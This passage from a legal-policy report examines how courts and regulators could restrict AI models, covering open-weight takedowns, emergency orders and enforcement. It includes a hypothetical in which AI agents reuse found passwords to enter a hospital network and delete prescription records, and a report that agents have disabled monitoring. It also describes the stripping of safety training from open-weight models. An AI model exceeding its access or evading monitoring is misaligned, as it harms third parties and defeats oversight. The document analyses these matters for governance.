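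*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not justify barring the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude for its website, an example Lin gave of how far Trump's ban reached.

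### The request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

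Until it does, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Department, whatever happens in the California case. Anthropic's loss under one statute matters more to its defense business than its win under the other.

### xAI's suits against state laws

xAI has used the same remedy against states. At the end of December 2025 it sued Bonta, as California's attorney general, over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law would expose trade secrets and force it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction. He accepted that details of a dataset could be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own too generally to show that they were. The music publishers lost their request against Anthropic partly for a similar lack of specifics.

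In April xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Weiser agreed the same month to pause enforcement. He gave up little, because the law had not yet taken effect. xAI got its delay without having to prove anything, so the pause doesn't show whether the law is constitutional.

### Two models withdrawn without a judge

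On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The department did this without going to court, and no court appears to have ordered a leading developer to take its best models off the market. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, argues that this and similar steps amount to licensing in practice.

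Neither Anthropic nor anyone else is publicly known to have challenged the withdrawal in court. A lawsuit might not have helped in time, because Anthropic had waited seventeen days for Lin's March injunction and another seven for it to take effect. An order on the same schedule would have come after the models were back.

The law was also less favorable. Anthropic had challenged the supply chain designation partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unreasonable decisions by federal agencies, but Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that act in 2018. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but it would have needed evidence of retaliation or unfair procedure as strong as the social media posts of 27 February.

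## Released weights: what an order can and cannot reach

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the company could comply because the models ran on computers it controlled or rented. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, cannot withdraw them in the same way. People who have downloaded the weights can keep using them, and the developer usually does not know who those people are.

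### What a download gives away

Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline with free software, compress it to fit a smaller computer, retrain it for another purpose and share copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the release of weights irreversible and notes that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt later fixes. A weights file has no connection to its developer, so the developer cannot use it to urge people to upgrade, as StreamCast could with Morpheus, a program that connected to the internet.

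The most popular open-weight models are the Qwen family from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Qwen models had been downloaded 942.1 million times by March 2026, and in February they were the basis for 69% of new derivative models. These figures cover many models of different sizes and ages, and one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times. Far fewer people therefore hold a copy, but still far too many for a plaintiff to sue them all.

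Whether people can run a copy on their own hardware depends on the model's size. If each parameter is compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a server with several expensive chips. Most people have to rent computing power to use a model that large, so a court could cut off many of them with an order against cloud companies.

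Holders can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face that someone had modified in this way between January 2024 and March 2026. This used to require some knowledge of how models work internally. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, reduced it to a single command, and new models of this kind rose from about 89 a month to about 338. A court would gain little by ordering the developer of an open-weight model to add safeguards like Anthropic's lyric filters, because people could remove them or keep the old version.

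### DeCSS in New York and California

Courts first faced this problem with DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. It appeared on the internet in October 1999 and spread quickly. Film studios sued in New York, and the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption, sued in California. The plaintiffs got different results because they relied on different laws.

In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), film studios sued under a federal statute that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, had posted one such tool, a program called DeCSS, on the magazine's website. After Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take it down, Corley linked to other sites that offered it. Kaplan then held a trial and permanently barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. He rejected the argument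 that an order was pointless because so many other people had the program, reasoning that a defendant who is causing harm is not excused because others are doing the same.

The federal appeals court in New York upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It held that computer code is speech because programmers can read it and learn from it. But code also makes a computer do something, and the statute targeted what DeCSS did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The court therefore applied a more lenient test than it would have for a ban on an opinion.

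The California case concerned trade secrets. The association's president said someone had obtained technology in DeCSS by reverse engineering a licensed DVD player program, in breach of its license. Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 demand letters in November 1999, and about 25 of the targeted sites came down. By late December, when the association sued Andrew Bunner and many others, it had found DeCSS or links to it on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries.

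The lawsuit encouraged people to spread DeCSS further. Protesters handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for the best way to distribute it. The trial judge refused a temporary restraining order, then granted a preliminary injunction on 21 January 2000. He worried that if posting a secret online destroyed its protection, thieves would post secrets as quickly and widely as possible. But he declined to ban links, according to Stanford CIS's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003).

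An appeals court overturned the injunction as a prior restraint. The California Supreme Court disagreed in 2003, holding that the order did not violate free speech if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether it did. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), the appeals court found that trade secret law did not justify the injunction. It reasoned that an injunction could not protect a secret "if there is no secret left to protect," and that the association had no evidence that Bunner's copy would add to the harm the general release had already done. The judges shared the trial judge's worry about thieves, but noted that the association could still seek a remedy after a trial.

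Like the DVD association, a developer that sued for theft of a trade secret after its weights leaked would have to act before the file spread. A state's case against a dangerous open-weight model would not depend on secrecy, but *Bunner* suggests that the state should bring evidence that each further copy would cause further harm.

### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, designs guns that people can make with a 3D printer. After it posted design files online in 2012, the State Department told it to remove them, because foreigners could download them and export law restricts sharing weapons data. The company sued, and in June 2018 the government agreed to let it publish the files.

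The company planned to release the files on 1 August but posted them on 27 July, when the first lawsuits to stop it arrived. Its lawyer, Josh Blackman, said of its founder, "He jumped the gun once all this litigation started happening" (Austin American-Statesman, *3D-printer gun plans proliferate despite court action*, 2018). Pennsylvania's attorney general said that more than 1,000 people had downloaded plans for an AR-15-style rifle by that Sunday (Washington Examiner, *More than 1,000 people download plans to 3-D print AR-15-style guns*).

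Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on 30 July, and Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington granted a temporary restraining order the next afternoon. The order, in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018), restrained only the federal agencies. It stopped them from putting the settlement into effect, so the old export restrictions applied again. Defense Distributed took the files down soon afterward.

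People had already copied the files. By six the next morning, CodeIsFreeSpeech.com reported more than 100,000 hits and nearly 1.5 terabytes of downloads, according to The Washington Times (2018), which said the order had backfired. Blackman (2020) wrote that the files "remain readily available to this day."

Blackman had told Judge Lasnik that an order could do no good once the files were online. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected that argument in its preliminary injunction of 27 August. Lasnik reasoned that a skilled user's ability to find a file in a remote corner of the internet "does not make the posting to Defense Distributed's site harmless." He also noted that the company had many unreleased files and would hardly have fought for years to publish them if publication made no difference.

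Lasnik's order reached more people than an injunction against Defense Distributed alone would have, because it relied on export rules that apply to everyone. People who reposted the files therefore risked breaking the law. The risk was small in practice, since the government had never prosecuted anyone for it, according to Blackman. In 2020 another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked an attempt to move the files to looser Commerce Department controls, the Washington State Attorney General's Office announced. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the decision to move the files.

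### Whether weights are speech

Lasnik assumed that the company had a First Amendment right to share the gun files, without deciding whether they were speech, and found that the likely harm to the states far outweighed the burden on the company. The company has asked courts in other litigation to decide whether the files are speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to give code for printing guns to anyone who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law.

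Defense Distributed lost in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The judges accepted that the First Amendment can protect code but said the company had not given enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). The court declined to rehear the case in April, according to Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026). In August, the company asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026).

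Under the Third Circuit's approach, a developer publishing weights would find it harder to claim First Amendment protection than a programmer publishing source code. Weights are billions of numbers produced by a training process, and nobody can read them to learn what their author meant. The developer's best answer is that researchers publish weights so that others can study a model and check claims about it, which is a normal part of scientific communication. Even a judge who agreed might follow *Corley* and allow a restriction aimed at what the model does when someone runs it.

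### Getty and the file itself

Copyright law offers another way to restrict weights, if the file counts as an unlawful copy. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, tested this in England against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Getty continued to claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported and distributed.

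Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled against Getty on this claim in November 2025. She accepted that an "article" in the statute can be something intangible, such as a file, but an infringing copy still has to be a copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the model's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy," although the developers had used copies of photographs to train it. The Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics a week later.

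Getty argues that a file can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy of a work, as long as making the file in the UK would have infringed copyright. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026.

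A win for Getty might affect only downloadable models. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability brought the weights into the UK only for the downloadable version. The web version ran on servers abroad, so the ruling would presumably not apply to it.

The appeal also matters to people who already have the weights. Under English law, a business infringes copyright if it keeps an infringing copy when it knows or has reason to believe that it is one. If the court ruled that the weights were such a copy, British companies could not safely keep using Stable Diffusion, even though Getty had never sued them. A hobbyist with a private copy would not face the same liability.

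### Who has to obey

Rule 65(d)(2) extends an injunction to anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it. The rule is harder to apply to companies that just keep doing what they did before. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an order against people who defamed them online, but the website Ripoff Report would not remove the posts. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the site did not have to, because doing nothing did not count as helping the defendants defy the order.

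A New York judge was stricter in *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015). Record companies had an order against the operators of a pirate music site. CloudFlare, which speeds up and protects websites, kept providing its services to the operators after it learned of the order. The judge held that the order covered CloudFlare too.

If the developer defied an order and left its weights on Hugging Face, the company would risk contempt by continuing to host them. But if strangers had uploaded their own copies before the order, they would not be acting for the developer, and neither would Hugging Face. A plaintiff who wanted those copies removed would need to sue Hugging Face. Against most state-law claims, the company would then invoke section 230, as Yelp did in *Hassell v. Bird*.

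Section 230 does not block federal copyright claims. A copyright owner can send Hugging Face a takedown notice, and the company has a strong reason to comply because doing so protects it from damages. If it refused, the owner could seek an injunction, but section 512(j) of the Copyright Act limits what a court may order a qualifying service to do:

- A host or search engine may have to cut off access to identified material at a particular place on its system, or close an infringer's account. A judge may order something else only if it is the least burdensome of the equally effective options.
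- An internet provider that only carries traffic may have to close a subscriber's account or take reasonable steps to block a specific location outside the United States.

The judge must consider the burden on the service, the harm to the copyright owner, and whether the order is technically feasible and likely to work. The service is normally entitled to notice and a chance to be heard. A publisher could use these rules if it convinced an American judge that a model's weights were an infringing copy, but a state could not use them because it was worried about cyberattacks.

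British and EU courts more readily order internet providers to block websites. That remedy suits a site devoted to piracy, but it would be a poor way to block access to one model on Hugging Face. Encryption hides which page a customer is visiting, so the provider would have to block the whole site, including its millions of lawful models.

Search engines are easier to control by court order, but an order against one may not work in every country. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada made Google remove from its results worldwide the websites of a company that had ignored orders to stop selling a rival's technology. A federal judge in California then held that Google did not have to obey in the United States, because the order conflicted with section 230.

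An American order against a Chinese developer such as Alibaba would face a similar obstacle, since a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce it. But American companies such as Hugging Face distribute many Chinese models. 10a Labs found that 38% of the repositories in its study of modified models on Hugging Face traced back to Chinese models. An American court could therefore do more to restrict the distribution of Alibaba's Qwen models than their development, though Alibaba also has its own site for sharing models.

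### How often removed models come back

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examines image models advertised for purposes that model-sharing sites restrict, most often sexual images. The researchers found 8,318 such models listed on CivArchive, which began as a way to keep models available after other sites removed them. Of these, 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai, the largest source of such models, but were still available through CivArchive. Many models therefore remain available after removal from one site, but the study does not show what share do, because the researchers did not start with every model Civitai had removed and check which survived.

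Models can also move in large numbers when a site changes its rules. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites an investigation suggesting that people moved about 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. Wang and colleagues saw many models move to CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy.

The copies are less scattered than they appear from these numbers. CivArchive mainly lists links, and Hugging Face is its main store for archived files. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore remove many of the files by acting against a few hundred users, although some users would probably upload them elsewhere.

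10a Labs found a similar concentration among language models. People had repackaged each modified model an average of 2.4 times, usually compressing it to run on a home computer, and three accounts had produced 52% of the copies. 10a Labs infers from this that models survive the removal of the original, but it did not track removals. One of those accounts, responsible for 11% of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data was collected, for reasons the report does not explain. Some of its files probably survive elsewhere, but its disappearance shows how much a host can remove by closing a single account.

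### A model withdrawn after a week

Tern is a hypothetical open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Its developer, a California company, releases it on 1 June. Within days, researchers show that Tern can write working attacks on software that many hospitals use. California's attorney general sues the developer, and on 8 June a judge orders the company to withdraw Tern and publish no further versions until trial. By then, people have downloaded the file 200,000 times and published 150 modified versions.

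| Who has Tern | Does the order bind them? | What probably happens |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Its download page and its hosted version close, and it releases no updates |
| Hugging Face | Only if it knowingly helps the developer disobey | It removes the copies it finds, to avoid trouble |
| A cloud company that sells access to Tern | No, if it acts independently | It drops Tern, because its large customers want no legal risk |
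| A start-up with a product built on Tern | No | It keeps its copy for now and plans to replace it |
| A model-sharing site in China | No | Downloads continue |
| Someone with the file on a home computer | No | They can run it, retrain it and share it |

If the developer asked a friend abroad to keep Tern online, both would be violating the order, and the court could punish the developer even if it could not reach the friend. Someone abroad who had downloaded Tern on 2 June and shared it without contacting the developer would be free to keep sharing it. Many open licenses are irrevocable, so the start-up might also keep its contractual right to use the model.

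The order does nothing about an attacker who already has Tern, which compresses to about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. But if the hospitals need six weeks to repair their software, and the order keeps some would-be attackers from finding Tern during those weeks, it may prevent real harm even though copies remain available indefinitely. The attorney general would want evidence from the hospitals about how long the repairs will take.

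The order is most effective against versions the developer has not yet released. Suppose the developer had planned to release a better model, Tern 2, in September. Nobody else has its weights, so the developer can fully comply by keeping them private. Other people could still improve the first Tern, but they would need to pay for the training themselves.

### Futile or merely incomplete

Critics of such orders can point out that both DeCSS and the gun files spread further after the plaintiffs went to court. The people most likely to obey an order are the least dangerous. A hospital that uses Tern to test its own defenses would probably delete it on its lawyers' advice, while a criminal would keep it. An order may also push users toward sites such as CivArchive, which has no content policy.

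Supporters can reply that most people do not go to much trouble to find a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removal by hosting sites can be "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users." 10a Labs provides some evidence for this. It found 1,643 applications that used or recommended modified models, and 30% of them relied on a single family, Dolphin. It attributes this mainly to Ollama, a popular tool for running models at home that can install Dolphin with one command. The number of applications also began to grow quickly before Heretic increased the supply of models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that easy access matters more than the number of models.

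Commercial services also depend on staying within the law. Wang and colleagues found that one company, Runware, sold access to 3,928 of the image models they had identified. A court can order such a company to stop selling access, and customers would notice the same day. Many of them would not know how to run a model themselves.

The disagreement depends mostly on how the harm arises. If each user adds a little, as with tools that undress people in photographs, an order that deters half of them could prevent about half the harm. But an order after release comes too late to prevent a disaster that one capable attacker could cause with a single copy. Lasnik's argument about hard-to-find files is therefore much more convincing for common crimes than for the catastrophic risks the California nonprofits describe.

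### Before release

Before release, the developer has the only copies of the weights, so one order can cover all of them. But the plaintiff also has the least evidence then, because nobody outside the company has used the model and its test results are private. The plaintiff must still show that harm is likely. After a release like Tern's, researchers can demonstrate the danger in court, but by then other people have copies of the weights.

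If weights count as speech, the presumption against prior restraint is also hardest to overcome at this stage. One judge did find it overcome in 1979, when the US government stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The order held for about six months, until a newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case. A developer could argue from this that an order is pointless if a rival is about to release an equally capable model.

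Asking for an order can also prompt a developer to release the weights sooner, as happened with the gun files. A plaintiff could try to avoid this by seeking a TRO without notifying the developer. But in *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an order against a political rally because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the organizers. If a judge treated weights as speech, the plaintiff would probably have to notify the developer, which could then publish the file in minutes.

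A judge who was unsure could forbid the developer to publish the weights until trial but let it offer the model as a hosted service. The developer would still earn money from the model and could fix it or switch it off if the plaintiff's fears proved right. Outside researchers could not examine the weights in the meantime, unless the judge let a few do so under a confidentiality order. If the developer won, it could publish the weights the next day, though it would have lost some time to its competitors.

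## How fast an emergency order could come and how it would be enforced

A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, so most of the delay after someone discovered a dangerous fault would come from the legal process. A well-prepared plaintiff with a narrow request might get an order in two or three days, but one who needed evidence from inside the company could wait months.

Suppose Wren, the invented chatbot, now includes an agent that does office work for businesses. On a Monday morning, a hospital group in San Francisco discovers that Wren agents have twice entered its network, using passwords they found in other companies' files, and have deleted prescription records. The group isn't a Wren customer, so it can't switch the agents off. It emails the company behind Wren, which replies that it is investigating but leaves the agents running.

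### The hospital's application, stage by stage

The hospital group applies for a temporary restraining order (TRO) in California state court. The ranges below are estimates based on how long courts have taken to decide comparable requests.

| Stage | If all goes well | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence and write the application | 1 day | 1–2 weeks |
| Notify the company and get a hearing | 1 court day | 3–5 days |
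| Ruling on the TRO | Same day | 1–3 days |
| Order takes effect | At once | 7 days |
| Appeals court decides whether to pause it | 2–7 days | 2 months |
| Ruling on a preliminary injunction | 2–3 weeks | 4 months |

The group can sue for trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. In California it covers computers if the intruder damages them or impairs how they work, and deleting prescriptions should qualify. The state's computer-crime law requires knowing access. The company can say it did not know about the first two intrusions, but after Monday's email it would have trouble saying that about a third. A researcher who had found the same fault in a home test would have no claim, because the agents had not injured him. The attorney general could sue under the UCL, and courts would presume harm, but states rarely move this quickly. Bonta sued about four months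 after the Hugging Face intrusion.

By Tuesday the group can gather its evidence, which consists of its own network logs, a pharmacist's sworn statement about the patients at risk, and the company's email. It can't find out in a day how many other networks the agents have entered, what causes the fault, or whether a repair would work.

California's court rules normally require the applicant to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. If the group's lawyers call the company early on Tuesday, a judge can hear them on Wednesday. Jane Doe got her order against OpenAI one business day after applying, though her lawyers had been preparing for longer. The company might also end the dispute at the hearing by giving an undertaking to suspend the agent, much as X did in Dublin.

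**The wording.** A workable order might have four parts:

- Until a hearing on 23 December, the company must not let Wren agents log in to any computer system that a customer has not registered with it.
- By Thursday evening, a named engineer must explain under oath how the company has done this.
- The company must keep all agent logs since 1 November.
- By Friday, it must give the group's lawyers the logs of every session that reached the hospitals.

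The company could obey the first part by building a registration check or by switching off the agent, and the rest of Wren would stay online either way.

A California judge can generally issue a temporary restraining order without requiring a bond, but must normally require one from a private plaintiff for a preliminary injunction. A hospital group could buy a $10 million bond for a small percentage of that amount.

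**The appeal.** In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that compels a party to act, but not one that only forbids something, so the company would argue that the order compels it to rebuild its login system. A federal order remains in force unless a judge pauses it. The Ninth Circuit took two days to act on Napster's request for a stay and seven to act on Perplexity's. It can take much longer if the applicant doesn't use the court's emergency procedure. In a case over canceled research grants, the government didn't use that procedure when it sought a partial stay of an injunction dated 23 June 2025, and the panel refused the request on 21 August (Christen, 2025).

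### Evidence inside the company and help for the judge

The hospital group's case is unusually easy because the agents left traces on its own computers. The evidence of most faults is in the developer's logs and test results, which a plaintiff can usually get only through a court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and more than two years later a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million ChatGPT output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In an emergency, a judge can order a small, specific disclosure much sooner. OpenAI had four days to give Doe's lawyers one man's chats.

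A judge may also need help to understand the evidence. After giving the parties a chance to be heard, a federal judge can appoint an expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, or a special master under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to take on part of the judge's work. Finding someone who understands frontier models and has no ties to the defendant or its competitors could easily take weeks, so at the TRO stage the judge would have to rely on the parties' own experts, who will probably disagree.

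Orders issued without the usual procedural steps to save time can be overturned on appeal. In December 1997, without first asking the parties, a federal judge in Washington appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a dispute over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows. The appeals court suspended the appointment within two months and canceled it in June 1998, along with a preliminary injunction the judge had granted without proper notice.

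### Harm that has not happened yet

Now suppose the Wren agents have not entered anyone's network, but experts fear they will. The best-known attempt to stop a technology on similar grounds targeted the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border.

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii in 2008, without lawyers. They alleged that the collider could create objects that would destroy the Earth, and that the US agencies that helped pay for it had not properly studied the danger. In *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy*, Gillmor (2008) dismissed the case on 26 September, sixteen days after the first beam circulated. She found that the American contribution, less than a tenth of the construction cost, was too small to trigger the environmental law they relied on.

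The appeals court ruled against Wagner for a more general reason, that he lacked standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff needs a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that this requires "some credible threat of harm," and that Wagner's alleged "potential adverse consequences" were too speculative. The judges added that the US government did not control the collider, so an order against the government would not have removed the danger.

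That second problem doesn't arise when a plaintiff sues the company that runs the model. The first does, but it doesn't rule out every claim about future harm. The Ninth Circuit has let a restaurant association challenge a local ban on gas connections without saying exactly when the ban would hurt a member. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 per person, because the environmental group had nearly half a million members and an expert could calculate that two to four of them would get cancer. Courts are evidently more receptive to a small, measured risk than to a catastrophic one that hasn't been measured.

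A plaintiff worried about Wren should therefore look for test results. If an outside laboratory ran the agent 200 times in a copy of an ordinary office network and it broke into a neighboring system three times, the plaintiff could estimate how often this would happen among thousands of customers. An executive's guess that AI has a 25% chance of going very badly cannot support such an estimate. But the worst risks, such as a loss of control over advanced AI, may be the hardest to measure this way because nobody can run repeated trials of them.

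Even if a plaintiff could measure the risk, a court might still refuse to issue a broad order. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), young people challenged three executive orders that promoted fossil fuels. *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge to Trump energy orders* (Clark, 2026) reports that the judges thought the link between the orders and the plaintiffs' future injuries was too speculative. They also held that federal courts lack the power to grant or enforce the injunction the plaintiffs wanted. A plaintiff seeking to stop AI development in general would face a similar objection. State courts have their own standing rules, which is another reason to sue there.

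### An order that changed ChatGPT

On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, days after news organizations asked her to. OpenAI had normally erased chats within about 30 days of a user deleting them. The news organizations suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats.

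Wang did not have to apply the four *Winter* factors because this was an order to preserve evidence. She refused to reconsider it a few days later, saying it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. District Judge Sidney Stein also rejected OpenAI's objections, noting that its user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

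The order affected hundreds of millions of people who weren't parties to the case. The app looked the same, but the delete button no longer did what users expected, and neither did the temporary chat mode. Wang turned down a user who asked to join the case and object. (Business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise were exempt.)

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats lasted 136 days, until 26 September. The two sides agreed to end it, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. But OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

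This is good evidence that a judge can alter a very popular hosted product within days, but weaker evidence that a judge would shut one down, because keeping data is cheap for OpenAI and does not directly lose it customers. A plaintiff could still seek the same kind of order in an emergency. The hospital group, for example, might get an order to preserve the agents' logs even if the judge refused to restrict the agents.

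### Making a company obey

A court has no staff to watch a developer's computers, so it usually starts by requiring a sworn compliance report. Anyone who signs a false report can be prosecuted for perjury. For a longer order, the judge can also appoint a monitor. After Microsoft lost a later antitrust case, three software experts with access to its source code checked its compliance until 2011. That precedent would make it hard for AI developers to argue that a similar arrangement is unworkable.

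If the company disobeys, the plaintiff asks the judge to hold it in contempt. In federal court, the plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence before the judge can impose daily fines. In California, a judge can fine a party up to $1,000 for each act of contempt. An intentional violation of a UCL injunction carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Because $6,000 a day would be trivial for a large AI company, the threat of jail for executives would matter more, as would a judge's willingness to count every forbidden login as a violation.

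### Apple's 27% commission

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple over its App Store in 2020. Apple normally took up to 30% of purchases inside apps and barred developers from directing customers to cheaper ways to pay. In 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had violated the UCL, the statute behind both California suits over frontier AI, and ordered it to let developers link to outside payment pages.

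The injunction took full effect in January 2024, after the appeals ended. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting purchases, although it had previously charged nothing on sales outside the app. After paying for card processing, developers saved almost nothing by using a link. In March, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction.

She held Apple in contempt on 30 April 2025, finding that it had violated the text and spirit of the injunction, and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. She also referred the case to federal prosecutors after finding that an Apple executive had lied under oath. Apple had announced its new fees publicly, but proving contempt took more than a year, partly because Apple was slow to produce the internal documents that explained its choices.

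The order has had a mixed reception since then:

- On 11 December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but not the total ban on commissions, which it called "more like a punitive criminal contempt sanction," as Perkins Coie reports. A civil sanction must push a party to obey and end when it does. The judges said that Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the links.
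- On 6 May 2026, Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the ruling, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026).
- On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to review one question, set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). It will decide whether a court can hold a party in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention the conduct.

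The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Apple (2026) argues that Rule 65 requires clear notice of the specific conduct an order prohibits. That is fair, but it would also reward companies for finding loopholes, and a temporary restraining order that lawyers draft overnight will have many. For example, the Wren company might respond to the hospital's order by letting customers register every computer on the internet with one click. If Apple wins, a federal judge might have to rewrite such an order before punishing anyone. The rewrite could take only a few days if the judge kept the case on an emergency schedule, but the agents would be free to log in until then.

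### Checking a ban on training

The hospitals could tell from their own logs whether Wren's agents had come back. A ban on training a new model is much harder to check because nobody outside the company sees the work.

A very large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and regularly saves enormous files, so an inspector with access to the company's job schedules and storage should be able to find one. Electricity use alone would not show whether the company was training a model, because the same chips also run models for customers. Smaller projects are easier to hide, because an engineer can retrain an existing model on a few machines in hours and might describe the work as testing. The inspector would also need access to rented computers and to any affiliate that could do the training instead.

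Even an honest company may not know everything that happens on its systems. OpenAI's agents have been able to disable monitoring, so its engineers could swear in good faith that a log is complete when it is not.

Several proposals would give outsiders a better view inside AI companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations and give them access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would go further and put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly models' capabilities grow. A judge enforcing a training ban could use those evaluators' findings instead of hiring a monitor.

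Employees may be the best source of information, since they would know about a secret training run. The July FRONTIER bill would let them report incidents confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes it for not protecting them from being fired for doing so.

The tools for this kind of checking are still immature. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Their request suggests that inspectors don't yet have the tools they need.

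### Emergency powers in Congress

Congress is considering proposals to let an official stop a dangerous model without going to court first, but none had become law by early December 2026. In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

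The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a detailed procedure. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text would work like this:

1. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk tells the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, deployment or internal use. It takes effect on delivery. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
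3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most.
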